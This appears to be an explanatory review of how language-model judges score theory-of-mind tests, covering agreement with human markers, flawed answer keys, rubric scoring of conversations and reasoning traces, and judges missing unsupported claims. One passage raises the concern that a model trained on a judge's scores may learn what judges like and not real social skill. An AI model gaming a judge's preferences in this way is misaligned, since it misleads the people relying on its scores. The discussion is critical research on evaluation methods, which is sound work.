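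F1 also doesn't show whether a model tends more to invent beliefs or to omit them. In the results from May 2026, Mistral-Large scored 54.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.0. The judge matched 86% of Mistral-Large's 8,785 listed beliefs to the key, but only 55% of Gemini's 22,991. Since Mistral-Large reached almost the same F1 with a much larger share of its beliefs matched, it must have missed more of the key. Precision, which is that matched share, is worth checking separately if the concern is invented mental states.

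### Agreement with human markers

To choose a judge, the team had people match 126 candidate tables to answer keys written by human experts, and then gave five models the same task. Qwen3 32B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral-Large each produced a third of the candidate tables. The last column of the table below gives the average absolute difference between the F1 from a judge's matches and the F1 from the human matches.

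| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cohen's kappa | F1 from human matches | F1 from judge's matches | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.76% | 0.757 | 58.21 | 64.51 | 10.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.80% | 0.687 | 57.74 | 69.33 | 12.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.36% | 0.691 | 57.74 | 65.71 | 13.79 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.85% | 0.444 | 57.74 | 75.29 | 19.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 74.06% | 0.375 | 57.74 | 67.82 | 24.94 |

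GPT-5's agreement is close to the 88.86% that the May version reports for human annotators marking the same rows. The May version also reports a much lower figure for GPT-5, 72.03%, on the same number of tables, and the other four judges' figures rose by 10 to 16 points between versions. The ranking of the judges stayed the same, but changes this large are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. The 126 tables also cover only 21 stories, three of each type. The team calculated its margin of error of about three points by resampling tables, so it probably understates how much the figure would vary with new stories.

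Every judge produced a higher average F1 than the human markers, so even with an answer key, the judges were on balance too generous, accepting matches that people rejected. The validation does not sort their mistakes into kinds.

Llama's F1 scores were 17.6 points too high on average, close to its average absolute difference of 19.1, so it must have overrated almost every table. DeepSeek's were 10.1 points too high on average, but its average absolute difference was 24.9, so it overrated many tables and underrated many others. A constant bias like Llama's does less harm to a ranking because it raises all the candidates together. Errors like DeepSeek's can reorder candidates even when the average looks reasonable.

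Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 agreed with the humans on 87.76% of decisions at the low reasoning setting that the team used and 87.89% at the medium setting.

### Changing the judge or the key

Bawatneh and colleagues replaced one model at a time to test how much the scores depend on their choice of models. When Llama-3.3 70B replaced GPT-5 as judge, candidates' F1 rose by between 14.3 and 18.8 points, although their lists had not changed. The scores rose because Llama accepted more pairs of beliefs as having the same meaning, as the human comparison would suggest.

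Scores from different judges therefore cannot be compared directly. Suppose GPT-5 gives one candidate 57 and Llama gives another 70. Based on the shifts the team measured, GPT-5 would have given the second candidate between 51 and 56, so the first candidate is probably better despite its lower score. Subtracting a fixed amount would not fully solve the problem, because the shift varied by up to 4.5 points between candidates.

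Replacing the Claude-written key with one that a Mistral model wrote had a smaller effect, raising scores by 1.6 to 7.1 points. The higher scores are not evidence that the Mistral key is better, because a key that lists fewer or plainer beliefs would also be easier to match.

Rankings are more reliable than absolute scores, but only where the gaps between candidates are wide. The top four candidates in the May results were within 3.6 points of one another: Gemma-3 27B (57.7), Mistral-Small 24B (56.0), Gemini 2.5 Flash (55.0) and Mistral-Large (54.1). Either replacement shifted some candidates by more than that relative to others, so the order of these four is not very reliable. Llama-3.1 8B came last with 37.4, six points behind the next candidate, and shifts in these ranges are too small to change its place.

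### What a key gets wrong

A judge that follows a key marks a reasonable belief as an error if the key does not contain it. The sample key for Alice and Bob has no row for Bob's knowledge that he left the room, so a candidate that includes this obvious belief loses precision.

The same key lists earlier beliefs beside later ones. It has Alice believing both that Bob is in the room and that he has left, and both that the object is in the box and that it is in the safe. A candidate might reasonably list only how things stand at the end of the story. It would then omit four rows, two of Alice's and two about the world, and score 89.5 if it got everything else right. That is lower than the 95.2 for the candidate that left out Bob's false belief. The rows are also worded without times, so a candidate that wrongly listed Alice as still believing the object was in the box would get credit for that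 row.

People who write answer keys disagree about what belongs in them. Two experts independently listed the beliefs in the 21 validation stories and then compared their lists. Of the 430 beliefs they reviewed, 360 (84%) needed no comment, and the rest led to additions, deletions or revisions.

Claude's lists differed more from the experts'. With GPT-5 as judge, Claude scored an F1 of 72.9 against the experts' agreed key, the best result of any model the team considered for writing the key. But F1 stays the same if the two lists swap roles, so the experts' own lists would score only about 73 against Claude's key, which makes a candidate's 57 much less alarming. The team checked Claude on those 21 stories only, and nobody audited the finished key for the other 895.

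Some of the remaining shortfall may come from candidates not knowing which beliefs they were expected to list. On the validation stories, four models gained between 13 and 22 points when the prompt added criteria for a good list, advice for each type of story and two worked examples. Llama-3.3 70B went from 45.5 to 67.5. Candidates received none of this help in the main test. The examples may also have improved the models' reasoning, but gains this large suggest a good part of the score depends on matching the expected style and level of detail.

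An answer key written by a model reflects that model's judgement about what people think. In one sample story, Rebecca tells her father shortly before her birthday that she likes animals, "especially dogs". According to the key, she believes that a dog would be a good present and that her father can buy her one. Both are plausible readings, but neither is in the text, and a candidate model that stayed closer to the evidence would score lower on recall. To reduce the risk that a judge would favour its own output, the team used models from different companies for the key and the judge, and kept GPT-5 out of the list-writing test.

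Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *ToMATO*, tried to give the key a firmer basis. They had Llama-3-70B play both characters in a conversation and, before each line, write down a thought the other character could not see, such as what the speaker felt or wanted. These thoughts became the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and human annotators and GPT-4o mini removed questions they considered invalid. This resembles using the storyteller's own account in the ferryman test, except that the storyteller here is a model playing a part. People who took the test chose the key's answer 87.3% of the time, so even with four options to choose from, they sometimes read a character differently from the key.

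Human checks do not remove every bad item either. Frei describes a conversation from the 2023 test in which Collin tells Elena about his family's New Year's Eve tradition, and she leaves. Nina then arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition, because she was not there when he described it. One candidate answered that Collin thinks she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena. This answer was marked wrong, although it is at least as good as the key's.

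### Right answers with wrong beliefs

Despite these faults, a list of beliefs can reveal errors that don't show up in a final answer. Bawatneh and colleagues gave candidates ToMBench's multiple-choice questions and, separately, asked them to list the characters' beliefs. In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including where Zhang Wei would look and where Xiao Gang expected him to look. But when listing beliefs, it wrote that Xiao Gang believes Zhang Wei knows about the move.

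Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different kind of mistake by listing a joke as a belief. In the story, Bohan meets Xiuya's enormous dog and tells her that she has an elephant, not a dog. Gemini correctly chose the answer that he was joking to make her laugh, but its list of Bohan's beliefs included both that Xiuya had a dog and that she had an elephant and no dog. Mistral-Small understood that a girl who disliked her blue train wanted to swap it for a boy's red one, but its list implied that the boy disliked his train too, which is not in the story.

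These are chosen examples, so they show that such mismatches happen but not how often. They also don't prove that the candidates reached the right answers by faulty reasoning, because a model may answer one prompt well and another badly, and the lists don't record how it chose its answers. The opposite mismatch can also occur. Gu and colleagues found that models correctly identified what Mary was unaware of but mispredicted what she would do.

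Kim and colleagues had already seen the same inconsistency between question formats, and called success on only some of them "illusory" theory of mind. They therefore gave credit only when a candidate correctly answered every type of question about the same piece of information. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 did this for 26.6% of question sets in June 2023, compared with 87.5% for people. Averaging over all the rows in a list penalizes a single error much less. Llama's mistaken row about the shirt was one of 21, so alone it would lower precision by less than five points.

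## Rating conversations and reasoning traces without an answer key

Some outputs have no single right answer. Two friends arguing over a blanket can settle the argument in several good ways, and a model can reach a correct conclusion about someone's beliefs by several routes. The judge then scores each output using a *rubric*, a list of qualities with a scale for each, but the rubric leaves the judge to set what earns a 6 out of 10. In a 2026 comparison covering 25 models, judges ranked the models much as people did on most qualities but often disagreed with people about individual responses. That study used ordinary chatbot replies, not theory-of-mind answers. Two other 2026 studies used judges to score reasoning traces about other minds, and neither reports checking those scores against human ones.

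### Scoring a conversation

SOTOPIA, a test that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, has two models act out a social situation. Each model receives a character with a private goal. In one scenario of this type, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, and one wants to keep it while the other wants to share. A judge then reads the whole conversation and scores each character. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used three of SOTOPIA's dimensions:

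- Goal, from 0 to 10: how far the character achieved its private goal.
- Relationship, from −5 to 5: whether the conversation preserved or improved the relationship between the two.
- Knowledge, from 0 to 10: whether the character learned something new and important.

None of these scores measures whether a character understood the other one. A camper might wrongly suppose that her friend is afraid of the dark, offer to share the blanket for that reason, and still score well on both goal and relationship. Hwang and colleagues accept this. They count a guess about someone's mental state as useful if it helps the character reach its goal, and do not check whether it is true. The scores therefore show only whether thinking about the other person helps the character.

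The team used the test to evaluate ToMA, a training method for small models. The model first writes two guesses about the characters' mental states and two replies for each guess. A simulation then continues the conversation for up to four turns, and a version of Google's Gemini Flash scores how well both characters reached their goals. The team trained the model on the guess-and-reply pairs with an average score of at least 9, or on the highest-scoring pair if none reached 9.

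GPT-5-mini was the main judge. Its scores were similar across repeated runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.13 points for goal, 0.04 for relationship and 0.29 for knowledge. To see whether the results depended on the judge, the team repeated the scoring with three other judges on 70 conversations from the hardest scenarios. The table gives the average score across the three dimensions for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the trained models.

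| Judge | Untrained | Untrained, but prompted to write down mental states | Trained on mental states only | ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.35 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.71 | 4.80 | 5.17 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 1.80 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3 | 3.01 | 4.16 | 4.22 | 4.28 |

All four judges ranked the plain untrained model last, so the benefit of writing down mental states does not depend on the judge, but the ranking of the other versions does. Gemini scored ToMA below the untrained model that had only been prompted, and both Gemini and DeepSeek preferred the version trained on mental states alone to ToMA. Hwang and colleagues write that ToMA consistently beat all the baselines, which is true under every judge for the other two models they trained, but not for this one.

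The judges also used the scales very differently. Gemini gave the untrained Qwen2.5-3B an average knowledge score of 6.86, while DeepSeek gave it 1.73. Yet the average correlation between any two judges' ratings was between 0.58 and 0.68. Correlation, written *r*, is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Constant differences don't affect it, so two judges would correlate perfectly even if one always scored five points higher than the other. As with lists of beliefs, scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

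A model trained on a judge's scores may also learn what judges like instead of becoming more socially skilled. Hwang and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work that trained models directly on replies that reached their goals, but they too selected their training examples by a judge's goal scores. Their results show that ToMA had not simply learned to please Gemini. Averaged over the three trained models, its gain over the untrained version was about 1.2 points with Gemini as judge and between 1.2 and 1.4 with the other three judges. But this comparison can't detect a preference that all four judges share. People would have to score the conversations to detect one, and the team did not ask them to.

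Three people instead checked whether the explanations given by the judge, GPT-5-mini, were valid for 25 conversations. By majority vote, they accepted 100% of the explanations for relationship, 96% for knowledge and 84% for goal. They rejected 4 of the 25 goal explanations, and with so few cases the true acceptance rate for goal could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%.

Accepting a reason is also much easier than agreeing on a score. "They agreed to share the blanket, although she wanted to keep it" could equally justify a 3 or a 6 out of 10 for the goal. A judge could therefore give valid reasons every time and still score far too low or too high. Reading the judge's reason first may also make people more likely to accept it. Having people score the conversations without seeing the judge's output would be a stronger check.

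### Single responses and whole models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and AI judges score the same responses independently. The study's main aim was to find out whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the responses on five qualities, each skipping those from its own company's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the same scales.

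On single responses, the correlation between judges and people ran from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It was higher when Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and compared the averages:

| Quality | What a high rating means | Model averages, same 300 responses | Model averages, judges rating all 2,500 | The same, corrected for noise in the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
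| Guardedness | cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, engages | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Deference | keeps to the request, withholds judgement | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The figures for the 300 shared responses are probably a little inflated, because Contreras picked those responses to cover the full range of the judges' scores, and a wider range tends to raise correlations.

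The last column corrects for noise in the human ratings. Contreras measured this noise by randomly splitting each model's human ratings into two halves and comparing them. For verbosity, the reliability of the human averages was only 0.31, where 1 would mean no noise. Even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with those ratings at no more than 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.53 by 0.56 gives a corrected value of 0.95. Contreras applied this correction to the models' self-descriptions but not to the judges. Applied to the judges, it suggests that they would agree well with a much larger panel of people on four of the five qualities. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 25 models. Even before correction, the uncertainty range for the verbosity correlation was 0.11 to 0.82.

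Deference is the exception, and the judges also agreed little with one another about it. The average correlation between two judges was 0.32 for deference and 0.83 for guardedness. It is fairly easy to see whether a reply is cautious, but judging whether it defers to the user requires a view of what the user was owed. Qualities such as insight into another person's feelings are probably closer to deference in this respect, although the study did not rate them.

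### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

Suppose chatbot A writes short replies and chatbot B writes long ones, but they are equally considerate and each reply deserves 3 out of 5. A judge makes random errors of one point up or down, and also gives long replies an extra point.

| Reply | Deserved score | Random error | Score for A (short) | Score for B (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 5 |
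| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In the averages, the random errors cancel out, but B keeps its undeserved extra point. More generally, if the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average over *n* replies is

bias² + (variance of the random error ÷ *n*)

With a bias of one point and a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 2 for a single reply, 1.25 for four and 1.01 for a hundred. More replies reduce only the variance term. Adding judges doesn't remove the bias either if they all favour long replies, because they will agree that B is better and their agreement will look like evidence that it is.

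A developer who ranks models by their average scores over a hundred replies each can tolerate a judge that is often wrong about individual replies. Averaging doesn't help when the judge is used to pick out individual examples, as Hwang and colleagues did to select training data, because each decision rests on a single noisy score.

Contreras found two possible sources of shared bias, the first of which is length. The judges' average verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras concludes that the judges' ratings depend almost entirely on length, while people give it moderate weight. But noise in the human ratings also lowers their correlation with length. The same correction as before raises it from 0.44 to about 0.79, so most of the gap may come from having too few human ratings.

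The second candidate still holds after that correction. On responsiveness, models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's, or 0.26 after correction. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation with the judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which shapes how they describe themselves and rate others. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042) and would not be after allowing for the five qualities tested. If the effect is real, though, comparing models' judgements with each other would not reveal it.

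### Rubric dimensions that measure the same thing

A rubric with several dimensions is useful only if the judge can tell them apart. A judge may instead base every score on one overall impression.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from real conversations in counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Most of it is multiple choice, but models also had to describe a speaker's mental state in their own words. Gemini 3 Pro then compared each description with one that a person had written about the same excerpt. It gave up to 3 points each for making the same claim about the mental state, tracing it to the same cause in the conversation, and being equally specific.

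The human description is only one reader's account, and many others could be just as good, but the judge had instructions to treat it as the gold standard and not to evaluate whether it was correct. DeepSeek V3 had correctly answered more than 96% of the multiple-choice questions about mental states, but it averaged only 1.72 out of 3 for making the same claim as the human description, where 2 means partial agreement. Yadav and colleagues think models write in more general terms than people but do not reason worse.

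The rubric makes that explanation hard to test, because a model can lose points twice for the same difference in detail. The difference lowers its specificity score, and the rubric also deducts a point for the claim itself if the model's version is broader or narrower than the person's. In the published averages for the 13 models that the judge marked, the three dimensions correlate with one another at between 0.94 and 0.98. Without the two weakest models, the correlations are still between 0.85 and 0.94, so the three scores show little more about how the models differ than one score would.

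High correlations don't prove that the judge failed to separate the dimensions, because a stronger model may be better at all three. Averaging also raises correlations by removing noise. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the scores for goal, relationship and knowledge correlated at only 0.11 to 0.29, but those figures compare single conversations, where noise lowers correlations, and a judge that scored at random would also produce low ones.

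A direct test would use answers that are good in one respect and bad in another. In the story about Alice and Bob, the answer "Bob thinks the ball is in the box because Alice told him so" states the right belief but gives the wrong cause. A judge that separates the two should give it full marks for the belief and low marks for the cause. If both scores drop, the judge is scoring the answer as a whole.

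### Marking the steps of an argument

A reasoning trace can show how a model went wrong even if its final answer is only a letter. It also gives the judge much more to assess, and a fluent trace can influence how the judge rates the answer.

In the hardest part of the test by Yadav and colleagues, a model reads a description of someone's mental state (belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust) and picks the conversation that fits it, without seeing what was said before. On the counselling questions, Gemini 3 Pro was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 15%, while guessing would give 25%. To find out how their reasoning differed, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 score 50 pairs of reasoning traces, one from each model, from 0 to 2 on each of four dimensions.

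| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute coverage | Refers to at least four of the six attributes | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Elimination specificity | Rejects each wrong option because it conflicts with a particular attribute | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Consistency verification | Checks the chosen option against most or all of the attributes | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| Structural language | Argues from consistency with the attributes, not from similarity of topic | 1.62 | 0.96 |
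| Total | | 6.02 | 3.88 |

The comparison's strengths are that the judge came from a different company than either candidate, did not know which model wrote each trace, and saw the traces in random order. Five of GPT-5's traces ignored the description and discussed unrelated content, but they cannot account for the whole gap, because even if all five scored 0, the other 45 would average about 4.3 out of 8.

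The main weakness is that the judge had the correct answer. Its instructions were to use this only to assess whether the trace's checking was sound, not to reward a trace for being right. But Gemini 3 Pro was right far more often, and a judge that has the answer may rate the steps leading to it more highly. The team could have tested this by having the judge rate the same traces again without the answer, or by comparing only traces that reached the same conclusion.

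The first dimension, coverage, has a separate problem because a trace earns full marks by referring to four attributes, whether or not it says anything sensible about them. Devine and colleagues tried a rule with the same flaw when scoring children's answers, giving credit for any mention of a mental state.

Yadav and colleagues also tested the traces without a judge, by giving them to weaker models as guidance. Mistral 24B's accuracy rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini 3 Pro's traces, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. Mistral Nemo's rose from 7% to 49% with Gemini 3 Pro's and to 12% with GPT-5's. The team masked direct and indirect references to the answer options, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can be passed on to other models. However, the weaker models may have mostly followed the stronger model's conclusion. Even with the option's letter removed, a trace that describes a conversation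 about fear of losing friends still points to the option containing that conversation. This would explain why the weaker models did much better with Gemini 3 Pro's traces, which were usually right, than with GPT-5's, which were usually wrong.

### One model as author, player and judge

Rocca and colleagues devised a word game that can be scored without a judge, because a program can check whether two players picked the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows, both should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon doesn't know the other player is a tailor. If neither knows, "bicycle" is the only neutral choice.

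The researchers used a judge to explain why players succeeded or failed. It sorted each trace by the most advanced reasoning in it:

- no reasoning about the other player;
- reasoning about what the other player will do;
- reasoning about what the other player knows or thinks;
- reasoning about what the other player thinks about the first player's thoughts.

The judge also checked whether any reasoning about minds fitted the facts in the prompt. When the players failed to match, it checked for eleven kinds of error, such as assuming that the other player knew something they had not been told.

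Rocca and colleagues' main conclusions from these marks are that players fail mainly because they lose track of who knows what, and that only two of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, consistently reasoned in line with the facts when asked to think about the other player. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written the scenarios and played the game best, so it was marking its own traces too. Gemma 4 31B is also a Google model. This does not show that the marks were biased, but self-preference is a known problem in judges, and the study had no second judge to rule it out.

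It also has no human marks to compare with. The researchers report that the annotations looked highly reliable on inspection, but they give no agreement figures and leave formal checks to later work. The four authors did mark ten traces together, but they then put all ten into the judge's prompt as examples, so those traces can't be used to test it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had another advantage because it wrote the scenarios, and a model is likely to find associations it came up with more obvious than other models do. In the game with a chef and a software engineer, for example, "server" is meant to suit both, but a player might reasonably link it only with the engineer. Under the judge's instructions, that is an error even if the player's own association is "very plausible", because it differs from the intended one.

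As in the study by Yadav and colleagues, the judge also had more information than it needed. Its prompt included the word the player had chosen and a label identifying whose profession that word belonged to. The ten examples may have encouraged it to rely on this information. Seven of them include a verdict on whether the reasoning fits the facts. Two of the verdicts are positive, and in both cases the player chose the expected word. Five are negative, and in four of those cases the player chose an unexpected word. In the fifth, a tailor chose the expected word, "scalpel", for the poor reason that surgery and tailoring both need precision. So the examples include a right choice made for a bad reason, but none shows sound reasoning that leads to an unexpected choice.

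The judge did not always treat failure as a sign of bad reasoning. When it checked failed games for specific errors, it found many games in which the players had correctly tracked what both of them knew. Hiding the chosen word and its label from the judge would show how much its other verdicts depend on them.

One of the ten examples also shows how the check on whether reasoning fits the prompt can miss an invented fact. The player is a tailor who knows nothing about the other player, yet writes in its trace that the other player "is also a tailor" and that both probably have a keen eye for detail. The authors classed this as reasoning about behaviour, so they marked the check, which covers only reasoning about mental states, as not applicable. The separate list of errors does include inventing the other player's profession, but the judge applied that list only to games in which the players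 failed to match. If the players had picked the same word, neither the check nor the list would have flagged the invention.

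## When judges accept claims the evidence does not support

An answer can correctly predict that Bob will go to the box and still say he has a suspicion that appears nowhere in the story. Little is known about how often judges accept such answers. The closest study used conversations between people searching a building. Judges flagged about 2,600 unsupported beliefs in models' output, but nobody counted the ones they missed. Most evidence on why judges miss errors comes from finance, mathematics and general knowledge. In those fields, judges are much less accurate on questions they cannot answer themselves, and weaker judges accept more wrong answers when the reasoning trace is fluent.

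### Contradicted, unsupported and unstated claims

In the ball story, Alice moves the ball from the box to the basket while Bob is out of the room. Claims about Alice and Bob can relate to this text in different ways.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob never saw the ball go into the box | Contradicted | He watched Alice put it there |
| Bob thinks the ball is in the box | Unstated but supported | He saw it go in and was away when Alice moved it |
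| Bob suspects that Alice is jealous | Unsupported | Nothing in the story points to this or rules it out |
| Alice moved the ball to trick Bob | Unsupported, though the timing hints at it | She moved it while he was out, but she may just have been tidying up |

The belief that the ball is in the box is not stated in the text, but the test is about that belief, so a judge that rejected any claim not stated in the text would reject every good answer.

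Contradicted claims are the easiest to catch because the judge can point to a sentence that conflicts with them. No sentence contradicts the claim about Bob's suspicion, so the judge has to read the whole text and conclude that nothing in it, alone or in combination, supports the claim. The claim also sounds plausible because people do get jealous, and readers often supply motives like this. Answering the question about the ferryman even requires them to. Comparing claims with an answer key doesn't show which ones are unsupported, because a belief missing from the key lowers precision whether it is unsupported or merely unstated.

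In *Are you with me?*, a study of two-person teams, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) draw a similar distinction between false and unsupported beliefs. A belief is false if it conflicts with established facts, and unsupported if no authoritative information exists to confirm or refute it. They point out that without established facts, nobody can tell a false belief from a true one. They also treat a belief as supported if the other team member shares it, which is weak support because two people can easily share a mistake.

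### Unsupported beliefs in search-task conversations

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025, later revised) tested how well models track what two people think during a real task. A searcher walks around one floor of a building looking for coloured boxes, while a director elsewhere gives instructions by voice, using a map that is partly wrong. The study used six of these dialogues that had video from a camera on the searcher's head, with 1,142 utterances in total.

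After each utterance, a candidate recorded any change in nine fields. These covered what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, their goals and commitments, and any belief they shared. The candidates were OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemma 8.5B, which had only the transcript. Two people did the same task without the video, and a pair who could watch it wrote the reference records. A judge then compared each record with the reference and sorted the differences into four types:

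- *Belief contradiction:* two opposing beliefs about the same fact, such as whether the green box is in room 2 or room 3.
- *False belief:* a belief that is wrong according to the video, such as that a room contains a green box when the box is pink.
- *Unsupported belief:* a belief that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.
- *Omission:* a belief, goal or commitment that is in the reference but missing from the record.

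Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' work by hand on the first dialogue. The last two columns of the table cover errors of all four types.

| Author of the record | Judge | Unsupported beliefs flagged, six dialogues | Per utterance | All errors flagged, dialogue 1 | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,510 | 1.32 | 528 | 383 (73%) |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 645 | 0.56 | 177 | 155 (88%) |
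| Gemma 8.5B | Gemma 8.5B | 446 | 0.39 | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 233 | 0.20 | 187 | 98 (52%) |

The judges flagged far more unsupported beliefs in the models' records than in the people's. Wrong flags can't explain this difference, at least in the first dialogue, where the judges flagged 231 unsupported beliefs in Claude's record, 86 in o3-mini's, 62 in Gemma's and 8 in the people's. The manual check found 145, 22 and 39 wrong flags in the three models' records. Even if all of those were for unsupported beliefs, 86, 64 and 23 correct flags would remain, each more than the people's 8.

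The judges counted a belief as unsupported if it was missing from the reference, so the count includes reasonable inferences that the reference writers did not record. In one example, the director says there is a cubicle on the searcher's right and then asks whether there is also a door straight ahead. o3-mini recorded that the director wanted to confirm features of the surroundings in order to navigate. The judge flagged this as unsupported, though it is hard to see why else the director would ask. In another example, Gemma inferred from the searcher's "yes" that the searcher knew where a platform and a cubicle were. The judge flagged that too, although the candidates' instructions included a worked example that drew similar conclusions from a "yes".

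The people without video may have had an advantage here. They followed the same procedure as the people who wrote the reference, so they probably had a similar sense of what was worth recording.

Because each model judged its own records, the results also can't distinguish a careless candidate from an over-strict judge. Claude may have had the most flags because it invented the most beliefs or because it flagged most readily. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz favour the first explanation, citing Claude's high rate of unsupported beliefs, but that rate comes from Claude's own judging. When Claude judged the people's records, nearly half its flags were wrong, which suggests it was at least partly over-strict. Gemma flagged only one omission in its own records across all six dialogues, either because it filled in nearly every field or because it rarely noticed gaps. Having all three models judge all four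 sets of records would separate these explanations. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recommend using a single outside judge in future.

The manual check covered only the errors that a judge had flagged, which is a more serious gap when the question is what judges miss. If a record contained 100 unsupported beliefs and a judge flagged 50 beliefs, 44 of them correctly, its accuracy on this check would be 88%, the same as o3-mini's, although it missed 56. The figures of 52% to 88% therefore measure how often flags are correct, but not how often unflagged beliefs are unsupported.

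The study's broader conclusion that unsupported beliefs build up over time is also doubtful. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz base it on the rates of these beliefs being highest in dialogues 3 and 5, the longest. But the rates for Claude and o3-mini are highest in dialogue 4, one of the shorter ones, and in a statistical test, the number of errors did not depend on how far into the dialogue an utterance came.

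They also conclude that models' errors come from unfounded extrapolation and not from confident mistakes, because the judges flagged only 51 false beliefs. But the judges also flagged 2,883 contradictions, and their instructions did not clearly separate contradictions from false beliefs. The paper's main text defines a contradiction as a conflict between the searcher's beliefs and the director's, while the example given to the judges was a conflict between a record and the reference. The judges therefore probably labelled many plain mistakes as contradictions. In that example, the reference puts the searcher at a cardboard box and the record puts the searcher in room 1, which could both be true if the box is in room 1.

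### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 200 questions about business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them, with full reference answers, and the other 40 came from the test that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. Six models answered every question, and three human experts marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unclear. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

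Five of the six models then judged the answers. Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the team knew which ones each judge could get right. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Same, with expert's reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | Same, with expert's reference |
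|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, no judge did much better than chance on questions it could not answer itself. A correct reference restored most of the lost agreement with the experts. Even the small Qwen model agreed with them more when given one than GPT-4o did without one. Writing its own reference first did not help GPT-4o, whose kappa on these questions was then 0.13.

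The reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa was 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges references they had deliberately made wrong, compared with 0.46 with no reference. References can also be wrong by accident. Of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the 2023 test, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. People don't need to write every reference themselves, though. References that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for those the experts wrote.

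None of these questions was about minds, but the same weakness should affect a judge that misreads a story. In the altered Sally-Anne story that de Haan and colleagues used, the flower lies on top of the chest, and Claude mistook it for the classic task. If Claude had judged another model's answer without an answer key, it would probably have accepted the same mistake. The risk is small with the standard story about Alice and Bob, which current models solve easily.

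A correct reference answer can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes a judge that compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge passed about 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong, but failed 15% of those they had accepted. Some of the accepted answers it failed were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Similarly, a judge given the reference answer "because he did not see the ball move" might fail "because he was out of the room".

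Reference answers are less useful for catching unsupported claims. If the reference answer is that Bob will look in the box, a judge can tell that an answer of "the basket" is wrong. But if an answer claims that Bob is jealous, the judge has nothing to compare the claim with, because there is nothing about jealousy in the reference or the story. Being able to solve the problem doesn't help much either, because a judge can know where Bob will look and still find it reasonable that he suspects Alice.

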